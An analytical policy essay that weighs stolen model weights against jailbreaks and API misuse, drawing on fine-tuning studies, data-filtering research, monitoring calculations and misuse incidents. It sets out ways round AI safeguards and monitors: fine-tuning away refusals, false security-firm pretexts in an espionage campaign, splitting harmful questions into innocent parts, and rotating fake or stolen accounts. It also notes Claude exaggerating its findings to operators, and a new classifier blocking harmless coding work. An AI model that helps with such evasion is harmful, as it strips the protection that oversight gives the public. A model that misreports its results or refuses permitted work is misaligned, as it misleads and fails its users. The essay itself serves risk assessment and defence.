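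Hadley's group put harmful requests to 27 models, making each request once and without a jailbreak. Two of the models were stripped versions that anyone could download, and they complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Across all 27 models, 57% of the answers were full refusals.

Hadley notes that stripping a model's safeguards gets harder as models grow, and that stripped models can lose some of their ability. He knew of no major developer that had tried to strip its own open model before release and published the result. Retraining can also have unexpected side effects. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in a November update to the *International AI Safety Report*, describe models that researchers had trained to write insecure code and that then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects. A thief wants a model that will harm other people while still giving its user good advice, so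 careless retraining could defeat the thief's purpose.

How much a thief gains from retraining also depends on how well the model's safeguards worked beforehand. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Retraining that model would save an attacker only a few retries. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's safeguarded Claude models, so a thief would gain much more by retraining a stolen copy of Claude.

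### OpenAI's attempt to make its own model dangerous

OpenAI ran the most thorough public test of added ability. Before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, it tried to make the model as dangerous as it could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who can't build such a model from scratch but has strong technical skills, can collect specialized data, and can spend at least a million dollars on computing.

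They first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. Its refusals fell to nearly zero, and it kept its ability on general tests. They then trained it further in biology, using specialist questions and a web browser, and in hacking, using software tools and 264 "capture the flag" challenges. In these puzzles, the player has to break into a program to find a hidden piece of text.

They compared the results with o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest closed models, and in biology with several open-weight models as well.

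| | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from retraining | Large on many tests, mostly because the model stopped refusing and browsed the web | Slight on professional-level puzzles, and within the margin of error |
| Compared with o3 | One point ahead on one of OpenAI's tests and behind on the others; about level on outside tests | Behind or level |
| Compared with other open models | Generally the best, often by little | Not tested |

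One biology test asked for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version beat the human experts. Much of that difference came from removing refusals rather than from greater ability. On finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, where refusals weren't the problem, the model still did worse than the experts, even after training aimed at that weakness.

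Retraining could not reduce refusals on the hacking tests because the original model had never refused the tasks. It failed mostly because of general weaknesses, such as managing its time badly, making mistakes with its tools and giving up too soon on promising approaches. On five simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it got hints. The researchers tried three other ways to improve the model's performance, and none added more than four percentage points.

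For biology, Wallace and colleagues used a helpful-only version of o3 to represent the most an attacker could get by jailbreaking. Their study therefore comes close to directly comparing retraining an open model with jailbreaking a better closed one, and jailbreaking did at least as well overall. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that even the retrained model fell short of OpenAI's "High" risk level in both fields. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

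The attacker in the study started with a model weaker than o3, but someone who stole a frontier model would already have one of the best. For theft, the comparison with o3 therefore matters less than how much retraining improved the model after it had stopped refusing. In biology, much of that improvement came from web browsing, which many public chatbots also offer. In hacking, the researchers could not distinguish the improvement from chance.

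These small gains might overstate what a thief could achieve, because Wallace and colleagues used OpenAI's own training methods, which are among the best in the world. But they had fairly little data, with no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and they gave the model only basic tools. They also didn't put back the dangerous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data, although they thought doing so might have helped more. OpenAI had an interest in finding that it could safely release its model, but SecureBio, an outside nonprofit, took part in the biology testing.

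### A case where further training worked

GLM-5.3, however, is evidence that retraining can make a model more capable. Z.ai made it better at coding and long tasks solely by fine-tuning its predecessor, GLM-5.2, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. During part of that training, the model practiced cyber tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

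Anthropic later gave both models 100 tasks that involved exploiting a flaw in a program to take full control of it. Vonk reports that GLM-5.2 scored zero and GLM-5.3 scored 4%. Claude Mythos Preview scored 6%. GLM-5.3's score is low, but fine-tuning had taken the model from never succeeding to sometimes succeeding, which it had failed to do in the gpt-oss study.

The two results don't necessarily conflict. GLM-5.3 came out a year later, and its predecessor was probably much better than gpt-oss at using tools and keeping to a plan. Specialist training may add little until a model can work steadily without losing track of what it is doing. If so, the gpt-oss result is a poor guide to a stolen model of late 2026, because GPT-6.2 Astra could hardly have broken into Zero Energy 12 times out of 12 if it used tools and kept to a plan as poorly as gpt-oss. However, Z.ai is a professional AI developer,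 and few thieves could match its staff or computing power.

Retraining helps an attacker most when it lets the model do something it could not do before. In the earlier example, the thief with 30 attempts could expect 0.3 successes. If retraining made each attempt a fifth more likely to succeed, that would rise to 0.36, a small change compared with the tenfold increase from extra attempts. But if the original model always fails at some essential step, the jailbreaker can expect no successes, however good the jailbreak, while a thief who trains the model to complete that step occasionally can expect a few.

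### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Developers can give a thief more to do by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model, so that removing its refusals isn't enough.

Removing dangerous knowledge from a model after training works poorly. Bengio, Clare and colleagues report that attackers can reverse this "unlearning" by fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples. Filtering the material out before training works better. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed biology text that might help with weapons from a model's training data. The model kept its general abilities and resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens. AISI, which took part in the work, called this more than ten times as effective as defenses added after training.

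Even a tenfold increase leaves the cost small. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that undoing that filter in a model with 6.9 billion parameters would take about $50 of computing, if the attacker already had suitable data. Retraining a model a hundred times larger on the same number of tokens would cost about $5,000, and a larger model may need more tokens. That cost might discourage a lone amateur, but not anyone capable of stealing the weights.

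Filtering can also fail from the start. OpenAI roughly halved several sets of biology data when it trained gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues found no clear difference between that model and o4-mini, which was trained on the full amount. Filtering worked better at Anthropic, where Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, reduced a model's accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge by 33%, measured against random guessing, while preserving its useful abilities. OpenAI left about half of the material in place, and that may be enough for a large model to learn the subject.

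The newest evidence comes from experiments by Maiwald and colleagues, which AISI published in October 2026. They used protein language models, which learn patterns in protein sequences much as a chatbot learns patterns in text. Developers usually publish these models' weights and often rely on filtering the training data to make them safer. The researchers trained models of five sizes, with and without data on viral proteins, and tested how well they could predict missing parts of a protein, the effects of mutations, and which parts of a folded protein touch.

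Filtering made the models worse with viral proteins but barely changed their performance on other proteins. The loss on viral proteins grew with model size. As the models went from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered ones improved only about 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins. Much of the measured loss came from a single family of viruses, so the effect on other families is less certain.

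Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing data, which restored nearly all of the lost performance. For the largest model, this cost between $47 and $79. Fine-tuning that model took three to six times as much computing as fine-tuning one a little under a quarter of its size, so filtering might become a real obstacle in much larger models. UK AISI summarizes the safeguard as "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". The tests measured skill with viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm, and nobody yet knows how to estimate one from the other.

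An attacker may not always need the data that developers filtered out of training. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, reports that harmful knowledge may persist in a filtered biological model, where common techniques can recover it.

Filtering is also less useful against theft because some developers will want to keep the dangerous ability for trusted customers, such as vaccine researchers. Maiwald and colleagues describe methods that confine the relevant knowledge to one part of a model, so that the developer can remove that part and offer both a full and a reduced version. This would protect the public version well, but the full version would also be on the developer's servers, and a thief would presumably take that one.

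Filtering may not be practical for hacking, because a model that knows nothing about software flaws would also be worse at fixing them. Casper and colleagues say filtering seems to work best when a developer removes a whole field of science from the training data, and they leave open whether it can limit skills closely tied to useful ones.

### How scarce are the data and the skill?

Skeptics can still doubt that many thieves would gain much from retraining. The $50 and $79 estimates cover only computing, for someone who already has the right data and knows how to use it. Wallace and colleagues needed specialists to assemble their biology data, and they note that some of this work probably takes more expertise than a novice has. Maiwald and colleagues likewise say that some attackers may not know how to fine-tune a large model.

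The objection that an attacker would lack training data is stronger for some kinds of data than for others. Most of the relevant protein sequences are public. Hacking exercises are also fairly easy to find or create, and a computer can often check whether an attack worked, so a model can practice thousands of times. Practical laboratory knowledge is much scarcer and slower to check. Retraining is therefore likely to add ability in hacking sooner than in biology.

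When Maiwald and colleagues filtered out data on only certain families of viruses, the models did worse mostly on those families, so they weren't making up for the missing data by generalizing from other viruses. This is somewhat encouraging for efforts to control data, because an attacker would need data on the right family. For most families, though, that data has been public for years.

Skill in machine learning is a weaker barrier than it was, because AI models can do more of the work. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the AI governance research organization GovAI, finds that language models help people remove safeguards from open biological models, and that data filtering slows these people but doesn't stop them. Someone who steals a frontier model can use that model as a capable assistant for retraining it. The thieves most likely to succeed, well-resourced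 states and insiders at AI companies, are also the most likely to have the skill already.

The skeptic's reply therefore works well only for people who have little expertise and receive a stolen model from somebody else, which is a fairly narrow group. Even they would benefit if that person had retrained the model first.

### Retraining through the provider

A jailbreaker may be able to fine-tune a model without having its weights. Some providers sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads examples, and the provider trains a private version of the model on its own servers. Hadley recalls an early case in which ten examples and a few dollars were enough to remove a commercial model's safety behavior. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) reports an attack that entirely removed the safeguards from the strongest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then offered for fine-tuning.

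If this worked on every model, an attacker with an account could get much of what a thief gets from retraining. But the provider can withhold its most dangerous models and inspect the training data. According to *Fine-Tuning Jailbreaks under Highly Constrained Black-Box Settings* (2025), OpenAI rejected an entire fine-tuning job if it flagged even one example as harmful, and it ran a safety check on the model after training.

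Screening is less likely to catch someone who wants to make the model more capable, because the training examples need not look harmful. Wallace and colleagues point out that training in general science or ordinary computer security could make a model more dangerous as a by-product. A customer could upload legitimate security exercises and get a model that is better at hacking. They would still have to get it to attack a real target while it runs on servers where the provider can use its classifiers and read the logs.

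The thief's retrained copy runs without those checks, and it can also help in finding weaknesses in similar closed models.

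## What changes when no provider can limit, watch or ban the user?

Someone who runs a stolen copy of a model escapes the provider's limits, bans and monitoring but has to supply their own computing power. A small-scale thief may therefore have less computing power available than a customer with many fake accounts.

### The cost of running a stolen copy

A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in the memory of the chips that run it. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, fill about 1,000 GB. Nvidia's H100, a common data-center chip, has 80 GB of memory, so the thief needs at least 13. These chips usually come in servers of eight. Two servers have 1,280 GB, which leaves about 280 GB for the text the model is processing.

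Real deployments match this estimate. vLLM is a popular program for running models, and its *moonshotai/Kimi-K2 Usage Guide* lists 16 chips as the smallest practical setup for the trillion-parameter Kimi K2. Storing the weights less precisely saves memory. The *Kimi-K2-Thinking Deployment Guide* lists eight H200s, newer Nvidia chips with more memory, for a version that uses about half a byte per parameter.

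Larger models don't always need more chips, because chip memory is also growing. AMD (2026) fitted Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, onto one server with eight of its recent chips. Thieves with older chips would need more of them. For example, NVIDIA's *Kimi K3* instructions specify 32 H200s.

The thief can rent chips instead of buying them. Amazon charges $47.76 an hour for a server with eight H100s, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026). Two of these servers cost about $2,300 a day, or $69,000 for 30 days. Prices range from $2 to $12 per chip per hour, according to Narahari's *H100 Rental Price in September 2026*, which was written for a company that rents out chips. The novice in Clymer and colleagues' safety case, who has $30,000, could rent both servers for 13 days at Amazon's price.

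That would be plenty for an attacker who mainly wants advice. In vLLM's test on 16 chips similar to the H100, Kimi K2 produced about 31 tokens a second handling one request at a time. Suppose an attacker needs 500 answers of 1,000 tokens each to plan a biological attack. The model could write them in four and a half hours, for about $430 in rent. If it reasoned at length before each answer and produced ten times as much text, the rent would be only about $4,300.

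Hacking takes more computing, and the thief may pay more for it than a customer would. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and $168 to break into the Zero Energy network. If a stolen model of equal ability worked at the same speed on the two rented servers, each break-in would cost about $1,470. Running several attacks at once would lower that cost. In vLLM's tests, H200s produced about 11 times as much output per second with 16 simultaneous requests as with one at a time. At the same rent, each break-in would then cost roughly $130.

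Providers save far more by combining requests from many customers. LMSYS's *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) explains that models like Kimi K2 use only a small part of their weights for each token. The chips therefore work efficiently only when they process many requests together, so the cost per token falls as the system grows.

If each copy of the trillion-parameter model serves 16 AI agents, running a thousand agents would take about 1,000 chips and cost roughly $144,000 a day at Amazon's price. A rich criminal group might afford that for a short time. Giving each agent its own copy would take 16,000 chips and cost $2.3 million a day, which only a government or a very large company could keep up.

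Whoever has the stolen weights might struggle to find chips to run them on. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes a rush for rented chips that had pushed H100 prices up 40%. A cloud company could also ask an unknown customer why they want 1,000 chips, and cancel the rental. But it wouldn't normally read the model's output, so it is a much weaker check than an AI provider.

### Scale through fake accounts

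Skeptics can reply that API access scales too. The best evidence comes from distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accuses the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the developers went through resellers that run networks of fake accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts running at once, and new accounts replaced any that Anthropic banned.

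Exposure did not stop the practice. Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* reports on a June letter in which Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges over about six weeks. Three months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had similarly found ways around its access restrictions.

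At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. Many honest businesses send more, so a cap on each account would hardly have slowed the campaign. A thief with two servers, running at the faster speed in vLLM's tests, could produce about 29,000 answers of 1,000 tokens a day. The thief would need about 1,600 chips to match Alibaba's volume.

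Skeptics therefore have the better argument on scale, at least for requests that look harmless. Most distillation requests look harmless because they ask for ordinary coding, reasoning or data analysis. Anthropic spotted distillation campaigns by their repetitive prompts, shared payment methods and coordinated timing.

Harmful requests are harder to multiply this way because the classifiers check each one, whichever account it comes from. Z.ai found this out when it tried to collect answers about hacking from Fable. According to Anthropic, the safeguards spoiled the results until Z.ai gave up. Its staff switched to the older Opus 4.6 and to another American company's model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

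A skeptic might also argue that a developer could get an unguarded model without stealing weights, by training its own on answers collected through an API, which is called distillation. Anthropic says its own research shows that a distilled model can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the collected answers contain little about either. But distillation takes a large training operation, which few would-be terrorists have. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in presenting distillation as dangerous, since it helps competitors.

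### How well bans and identity checks work

Anthropic banned 832 accounts for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It finds such accounts through automated checks and human investigations. When it suspects that a user is reselling access or connecting from a country it doesn't serve, it can demand proof of identity and ban the user if they fail to provide it.

Attackers can avoid these checks by using someone else's account. Programs access a model with an API key, which works like a password. Someone who steals a key can use the model for free, and the provider's records point to the key's owner. Anthropic describes one activist hacker who ran a month-long campaign against European political organizations entirely on stolen keys. The hacker got into the internal systems of at least 14 of 42 targets. In another case, criminals used one victim's key for about three weeks.

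Organized users also come back after a ban. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made the chikungunya virus, which causes severe and lasting pain, better at spreading and at evading immunity. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave researchers in unsupported countries covert access to Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. The platform also turned to a competitor's model for questions that Claude would refuse, and hid some of its traffic by using a service that doesn't retain customers' data.

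Such users get far more than the three attempts allowed in the earlier example. If the jailbreaker had 15 attempts, the thief's advantage would fall from 22 times to about four times.

But Anthropic found almost none of this activity on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. Apart from one distillation campaign, the misuse cases in its September review involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. A researcher working on dangerous forms of bird flu used only two of the company's weakest models, because the classifiers on the stronger ones blocked the work. Anthropic judged that the models' help was mostly clerical. It can count only the misuse it notices, so it may have missed some on Fable or Mythos. Still, the known cases suggest that evading bans is much easier than getting dangerous help from the best-guarded models.

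Some attackers evidently want more than public access can give them. One criminal group with a supply of stolen keys attacked about 30 AI companies in four days in a failed attempt to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released.

### A spying campaign that began with a jailbreak

The best-documented case of large-scale misuse through an API is a spying campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

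The operators built software that divided each attack into small tasks and assigned them to several Claude agents. The agents mapped networks, looked for flaws, wrote and tested exploits, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. People chose the targets and approved a few major steps, such as moving from scanning a network to attacking it. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, the model worked for one to four hours and needed two to ten minutes of a person's time.

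To get past Claude's refusals, the operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms that were testing their clients' defenses. Each task also looked legitimate by itself. They used mostly standard, freely available hacking tools.

At its busiest, the group sent thousands of requests, several every second, and this volume of activity eventually led Anthropic to notice it. Over the next ten days, Anthropic worked out the extent of the campaign and banned the accounts as it found them. It also warned affected organizations and contacted the authorities.

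The case supports both sides. A well-resourced, state-sponsored group needed only a false pretext to get a public model to do a hacking team's work, as a skeptic would expect. Monitoring came too late to prevent several break-ins. There were also signs that the group had already given other teams its access to the victims' networks, and banning its Claude accounts wouldn't have removed those teams.

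With a stolen copy of the model, the group could have continued until the victims noticed the attacks themselves. No provider would have connected the attacks or warned the other targets. Anthropic gives no start date for the campaign, so it is hard to tell how much the monitoring shortened it.

A stolen copy of Claude would have made the same mistakes the group already had to deal with. Claude often exaggerated its findings. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its claims.

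The public also knows about this campaign only because the provider caught it. The case shows that monitoring can end a serious attack, but not how often attacks go undetected.

### The case for monitoring

The argument that a provider has to catch only one of a plotter's many requests comes from Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research. In 2024 they described how a provider might apply it. For biology, the provider would first remove the subject from the main model's training data. Customers who need help with biology would use a separate version, and would have to show identification such as a passport and perhaps pay five times the usual price. Several different monitoring models would check each request, and human experts would read the most suspicious ones. If the experts found evidence of a plot or a jailbreak attempt, the provider would permanently ban the customer, and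 it would refer suspected plotters to the FBI.

The following table shows the chance of catching a plotter at least once, assuming that the monitors flag each harmful request independently.

| Chance of flagging each harmful request | Plot of 20 requests | 100 requests | 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 99.4% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 18% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 63% |

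In Greenblatt and Shlegeris's case of 5% and 100 requests, about one plotter in 170 escapes. If 200 people tried, there would be a 69% chance that at least one escaped. Greenblatt and Shlegeris reply that the provider would notice so many attempts and could respond. For example, if there were more than three open FBI investigations, it could spend more on human checks or shut the biology service down.

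The assumption of independence is a bigger weakness. An attacker who found a way to fool every monitor could reuse it, and the hundredth request would be no more likely to fail than the first. Greenblatt and Shlegeris acknowledge this but hope that an attacker could not find such a method without failing first and getting banned. With fake accounts or stolen keys, though, an attacker could keep trying after a ban. A passport check would help only if it were hard to evade.

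Their plan for hacking is less strict because AI-assisted hacking causes a catastrophe only when done in bulk. They guess that keeping criminal requests below 100,000 might keep the damage under $100 million. At the faster speed that vLLM measured, a thief with two servers could generate 100,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each in about three and a half days.

None of this helps against a stolen copy. In the comments on *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs*, the forum version of the post, Greenblatt says he assumes the developer has already made the model hard to steal. Using this argument to show that jailbreaks are manageable therefore also gives a reason to protect the weights.

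Another commenter said that monitoring might not be enough even for a well-guarded model. If AI becomes better than any human expert at finding toxic substances, a handful of answers might be enough to cause a disaster, leaving few chances to catch the user. Someone replied that a person could screen every request to such specialized systems.

### Harmful work in innocent pieces

Monitoring also depends on harmful requests looking at least a little suspicious. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) tested a way around this. A weak model without safeguards broke a harmful question into innocent-looking parts, put them to a strong, safeguarded model, and used the replies to work out an answer to the original question.

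The test used 50 multiple-choice biology questions that weak models usually got wrong and that at least one safety-trained model refused to answer. The table shows how often four strong models led to the right answer.

| Strong model | Asked directly | Best of four jailbreaks | Question split into parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
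| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |

Splitting made the biggest difference on GPT-5, the model that best resisted ordinary jailbreaks. Better refusals may therefore push attackers toward requests that are harder to recognize as harmful.

But splitting the questions also lost much of the strong model's ability. Brown and colleagues kept only questions on which three strong, more compliant models all agreed, and treated the shared answer as correct, so those three models would score 100%. If guessing scores about 25%, the weak model with GPT-5's help covered only about a third of the distance between guessing and a perfect score. When the strong model was willing to answer, splitting a question gave worse results than asking it directly, which a thief can do every time.

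The split requests were also harder to detect than jailbreaks. Brown and colleagues measured how often a detector rated a randomly chosen harmful request as more suspicious than a harmless one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. For a standard detector, the figure was 71% for jailbreaks and 60% for split requests. Training it on examples of each attack raised these figures to 89% and 76%.

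Detection improved when the researchers looked at users instead of single requests. They kept a list of each user's most suspicious requests and had a larger model judge them together, which raised its score from 71% to 86%. But attackers could cause many more false alarms by hiding harmful requests among a large number of innocent ones. The method also assumes the provider can link all of a person's requests, which fake accounts make difficult. The detectors were small, openly available models, so a large developer's private systems may do better.

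Splitting a question also takes more requests, which gives monitors more chances to catch the attacker. Brown and colleagues allowed up to 12 requests to the strong model for each question, so a project that needs 20 answers could take 240 requests. If the monitors flag 5% of direct requests, an attacker who asks 20 questions directly has a 64% chance of getting caught. Splitting them into 240 requests is safer only if the monitors flag less than about 0.4% of those requests.

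In the worst case for the provider, the parts look exactly like ordinary questions. Greenblatt and Shlegeris's monitors would then flag 0.1% of the attacker's requests, the same share as they would flag by mistake among innocent ones. Over 240 requests, the attacker would have a 21% chance of being flagged at least once, the same as an honest customer who sent as many. A human reviewer might then see only a normal biology question and let the attacker continue.

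### Who gains most from secrecy

Hackers who use a stolen copy avoid detection by the provider, but their victims may still notice an intrusion and investigate it, although many organizations detect attacks slowly or not at all. Hackers who want volume may do better with thousands of fake accounts than by running a stolen copy on a few rented servers, provided their requests get past the provider's classifiers.

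Someone planning a biological attack needs much less computing power and has more reason to hide. There may be no victim to raise the alarm before the attack, so a suspicious conversation with an AI model could be one of the few early warnings. Anthropic learned of the chikungunya project because someone asked Claude for help with a grant application, and Anthropic passed its findings to the authorities. If the researchers had used a stolen copy of the model, Anthropic would not have seen the request.

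Someone planning a biological attack with a stolen model could still attract attention by buying equipment or materials, recruiting helpers or renting servers. But they could ask the model as many questions as they liked, including clumsy ones that would alarm a provider. This would help beginners most, since an expert knows how to make a dangerous question sound routine.

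## Do jailbreaks get repaired while stolen weights stay usable?

A provider that learns of a jailbreak can change its safeguards so that the attack stops working for everyone at once, but it can't change anything on a thief's machines. Skeptics answer that an attacker who loses one jailbreak will find another. The benefit of a repair therefore depends on how quickly attackers find jailbreaks and how quickly providers fix them. The best-documented repair took place in June 2026.

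### Three weeks in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday, June 9. It had told the US government the release date several times and heard no objection, a source close to the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had got past the model's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

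Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's request and describes it in the firm's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. The model refused to review the code for security issues but agreed to fix it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the fixes. In one case, according to Anthropic, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

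Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 5:21 p.m. the company received an export-control order that barred all foreign nationals, including those on its staff, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Users lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m., roughly a day after Amazon's call.

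In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected to recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users over one narrow jailbreak. It later tested whether other models could do what the jailbroken Fable 5 had done. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable 5, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried could write the same exploit, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, the jailbreak gave an attacker nothing new, and it would probably score 0 on the severity scale Anthropic proposed soon afterwards.

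Many outside experts took Anthropic's side. Moussouris argued that finding flaws, fixing them and testing the fixes is what defenders do every day. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the order, according to The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers*. Senator Mark Warner told CyberScoop that restricting a model might sometimes be right, but only under clear and consistent rules (*Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*).

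In the government's defense, a source familiar with its thinking told Axios that Anthropic could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #75* pointed out that Anthropic itself had judged the model too dangerous to release without safeguards. If people could easily jailbreak those safeguards, a government might reasonably step in. That argument is sound, but Amazon's report was weak evidence that the safeguards were easy to jailbreak, because the jailbreak had not reached the abilities that worried Anthropic.

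It is unclear whether Anthropic could have patched the jailbreak sooner. White House adviser David Sacks said the company had refused to, while Anthropic said it had received only a verbal account of the jailbreak. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* notes that no public evidence shows which version is right.

Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and passes the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The government allowed some US organizations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 came back the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

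Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behavior without making the model worse for defenders. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she wrote that this had happened. The repair worked against the reported technique, but it also made the model worse for honest programmers.

A provider can also correct a safeguard that is too strict. In August, Anthropic retuned Fable 5's biology safeguards, which cut the number of biology questions sent to a weaker model by about 85%, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

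### The same steps with a stolen copy

Suppose that someone had stolen the model behind Fable 5 in June. Almost none of these steps would have affected the thief.

| Step | Public Fable 5 | Stolen copy |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Amazon's researchers tested the model and reported a problem | Possibly nobody but the thief knows the copy exists |
| Suspension | All users lost access within hours of the order | The copy keeps running |
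| Investigation | Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, partly to study jailbreaks | Anthropic has no records of its use |
| Repair | Anthropic added a classifier on its own servers | The thief has no reason to install it |
| Later adjustment | Anthropic can tighten or loosen the safeguards at any time | Only the thief can change the model |

A government that knew about the theft could still warn likely targets, press a cloud company to stop renting chips to the thief, or try to seize the machines. All of this depends on finding out who has the copy and where it is, and a foreign state that had stolen it would be very unlikely to cooperate.

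Switching off the public service after a theft could make matters worse, because defenders would lose the model while the thief kept using it. The suspension in June cut off attackers as well as defenders. After a theft, the developer might do better to give security teams more access, so that they could find the flaws in their own systems first.

The developer also can't update a stolen copy in response to what it learns later. If researchers discover a year after release that a model has a dangerous ability nobody had tested for, the developer can add a classifier for it or withdraw the model from its own service, but a thief who reads about the discovery can still try the ability out.

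### Jailbreaks are renewable

The skeptic replies that losing a jailbreak is only a setback. 0DIN, a security company, tests each new model against its catalog of known jailbreaks. Eleven of them worked on Fable 5 on its first day, without any new research, according to 0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines. We already had 11*. Some jailbreaks evidently keep working on models newer than the ones they were written for.

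0DIN sells jailbreak scanning, so it benefits from a high count. The count also doesn't measure how much harm each jailbreak could enable. According to Anthropic, nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by the end of June, so the eleven jailbreaks may all have been minor or narrow. But people keep finding new jailbreaks for other models, and AISI expected to find more in GPT-5.6 even after OpenAI's repairs.

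A simple formula shows how much an attacker loses to repairs:

**Share of time with a working jailbreak = time it lasts ÷ (time to find it + time it lasts)**

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker takes 10 days to find each jailbreak and the provider fixes it 5 days later. The attacker then has a working jailbreak for 5 days in every 15, or a third of the time, while someone who has stolen the weights has a working model all the time.

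The next table varies both numbers. The seven hours in the first row is roughly how long AISI's experts took to jailbreak the better defended of the two models Davies compared. The other figures are invented.

| Time to find a jailbreak | Lasts 1 day | Lasts 5 days | Lasts 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 hours | 77% | 94% | 99% |
| 10 days | 9% | 33% | 75% |
| 100 days | 1% | 5% | 23% |

Repairs hardly slow down a team that needs only seven hours to find a new jailbreak. To ensure that such a team has a working jailbreak no more than a third of the time, the provider would have to close each one within three and a half hours of its discovery. Even a slow repair is a serious obstacle for someone who needs 100 days. Seven hours is a best case for the attacker, because AISI's experts had advantages that outsiders lack.

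The formula also assumes the attacker starts looking for a new jailbreak only after losing the old one. An attacker who never stops looking, and finds one every 10 days, would have a working jailbreak half the time. An attacker could also save several and use them one after another, though a saved jailbreak may stop working if the provider happens to fix it or somebody else reports it.

Interruptions matter more for some projects than for others. With the original numbers, someone who needs the model's help on 20 separate days would need four jailbreaks and 60 days, while a thief would finish in 20. A plotter who expects to spend a year on laboratory work can probably tolerate the delay, but a hacker who loses the model halfway through a break-in may not get a second chance, because the victim may notice the intrusion in the meantime.

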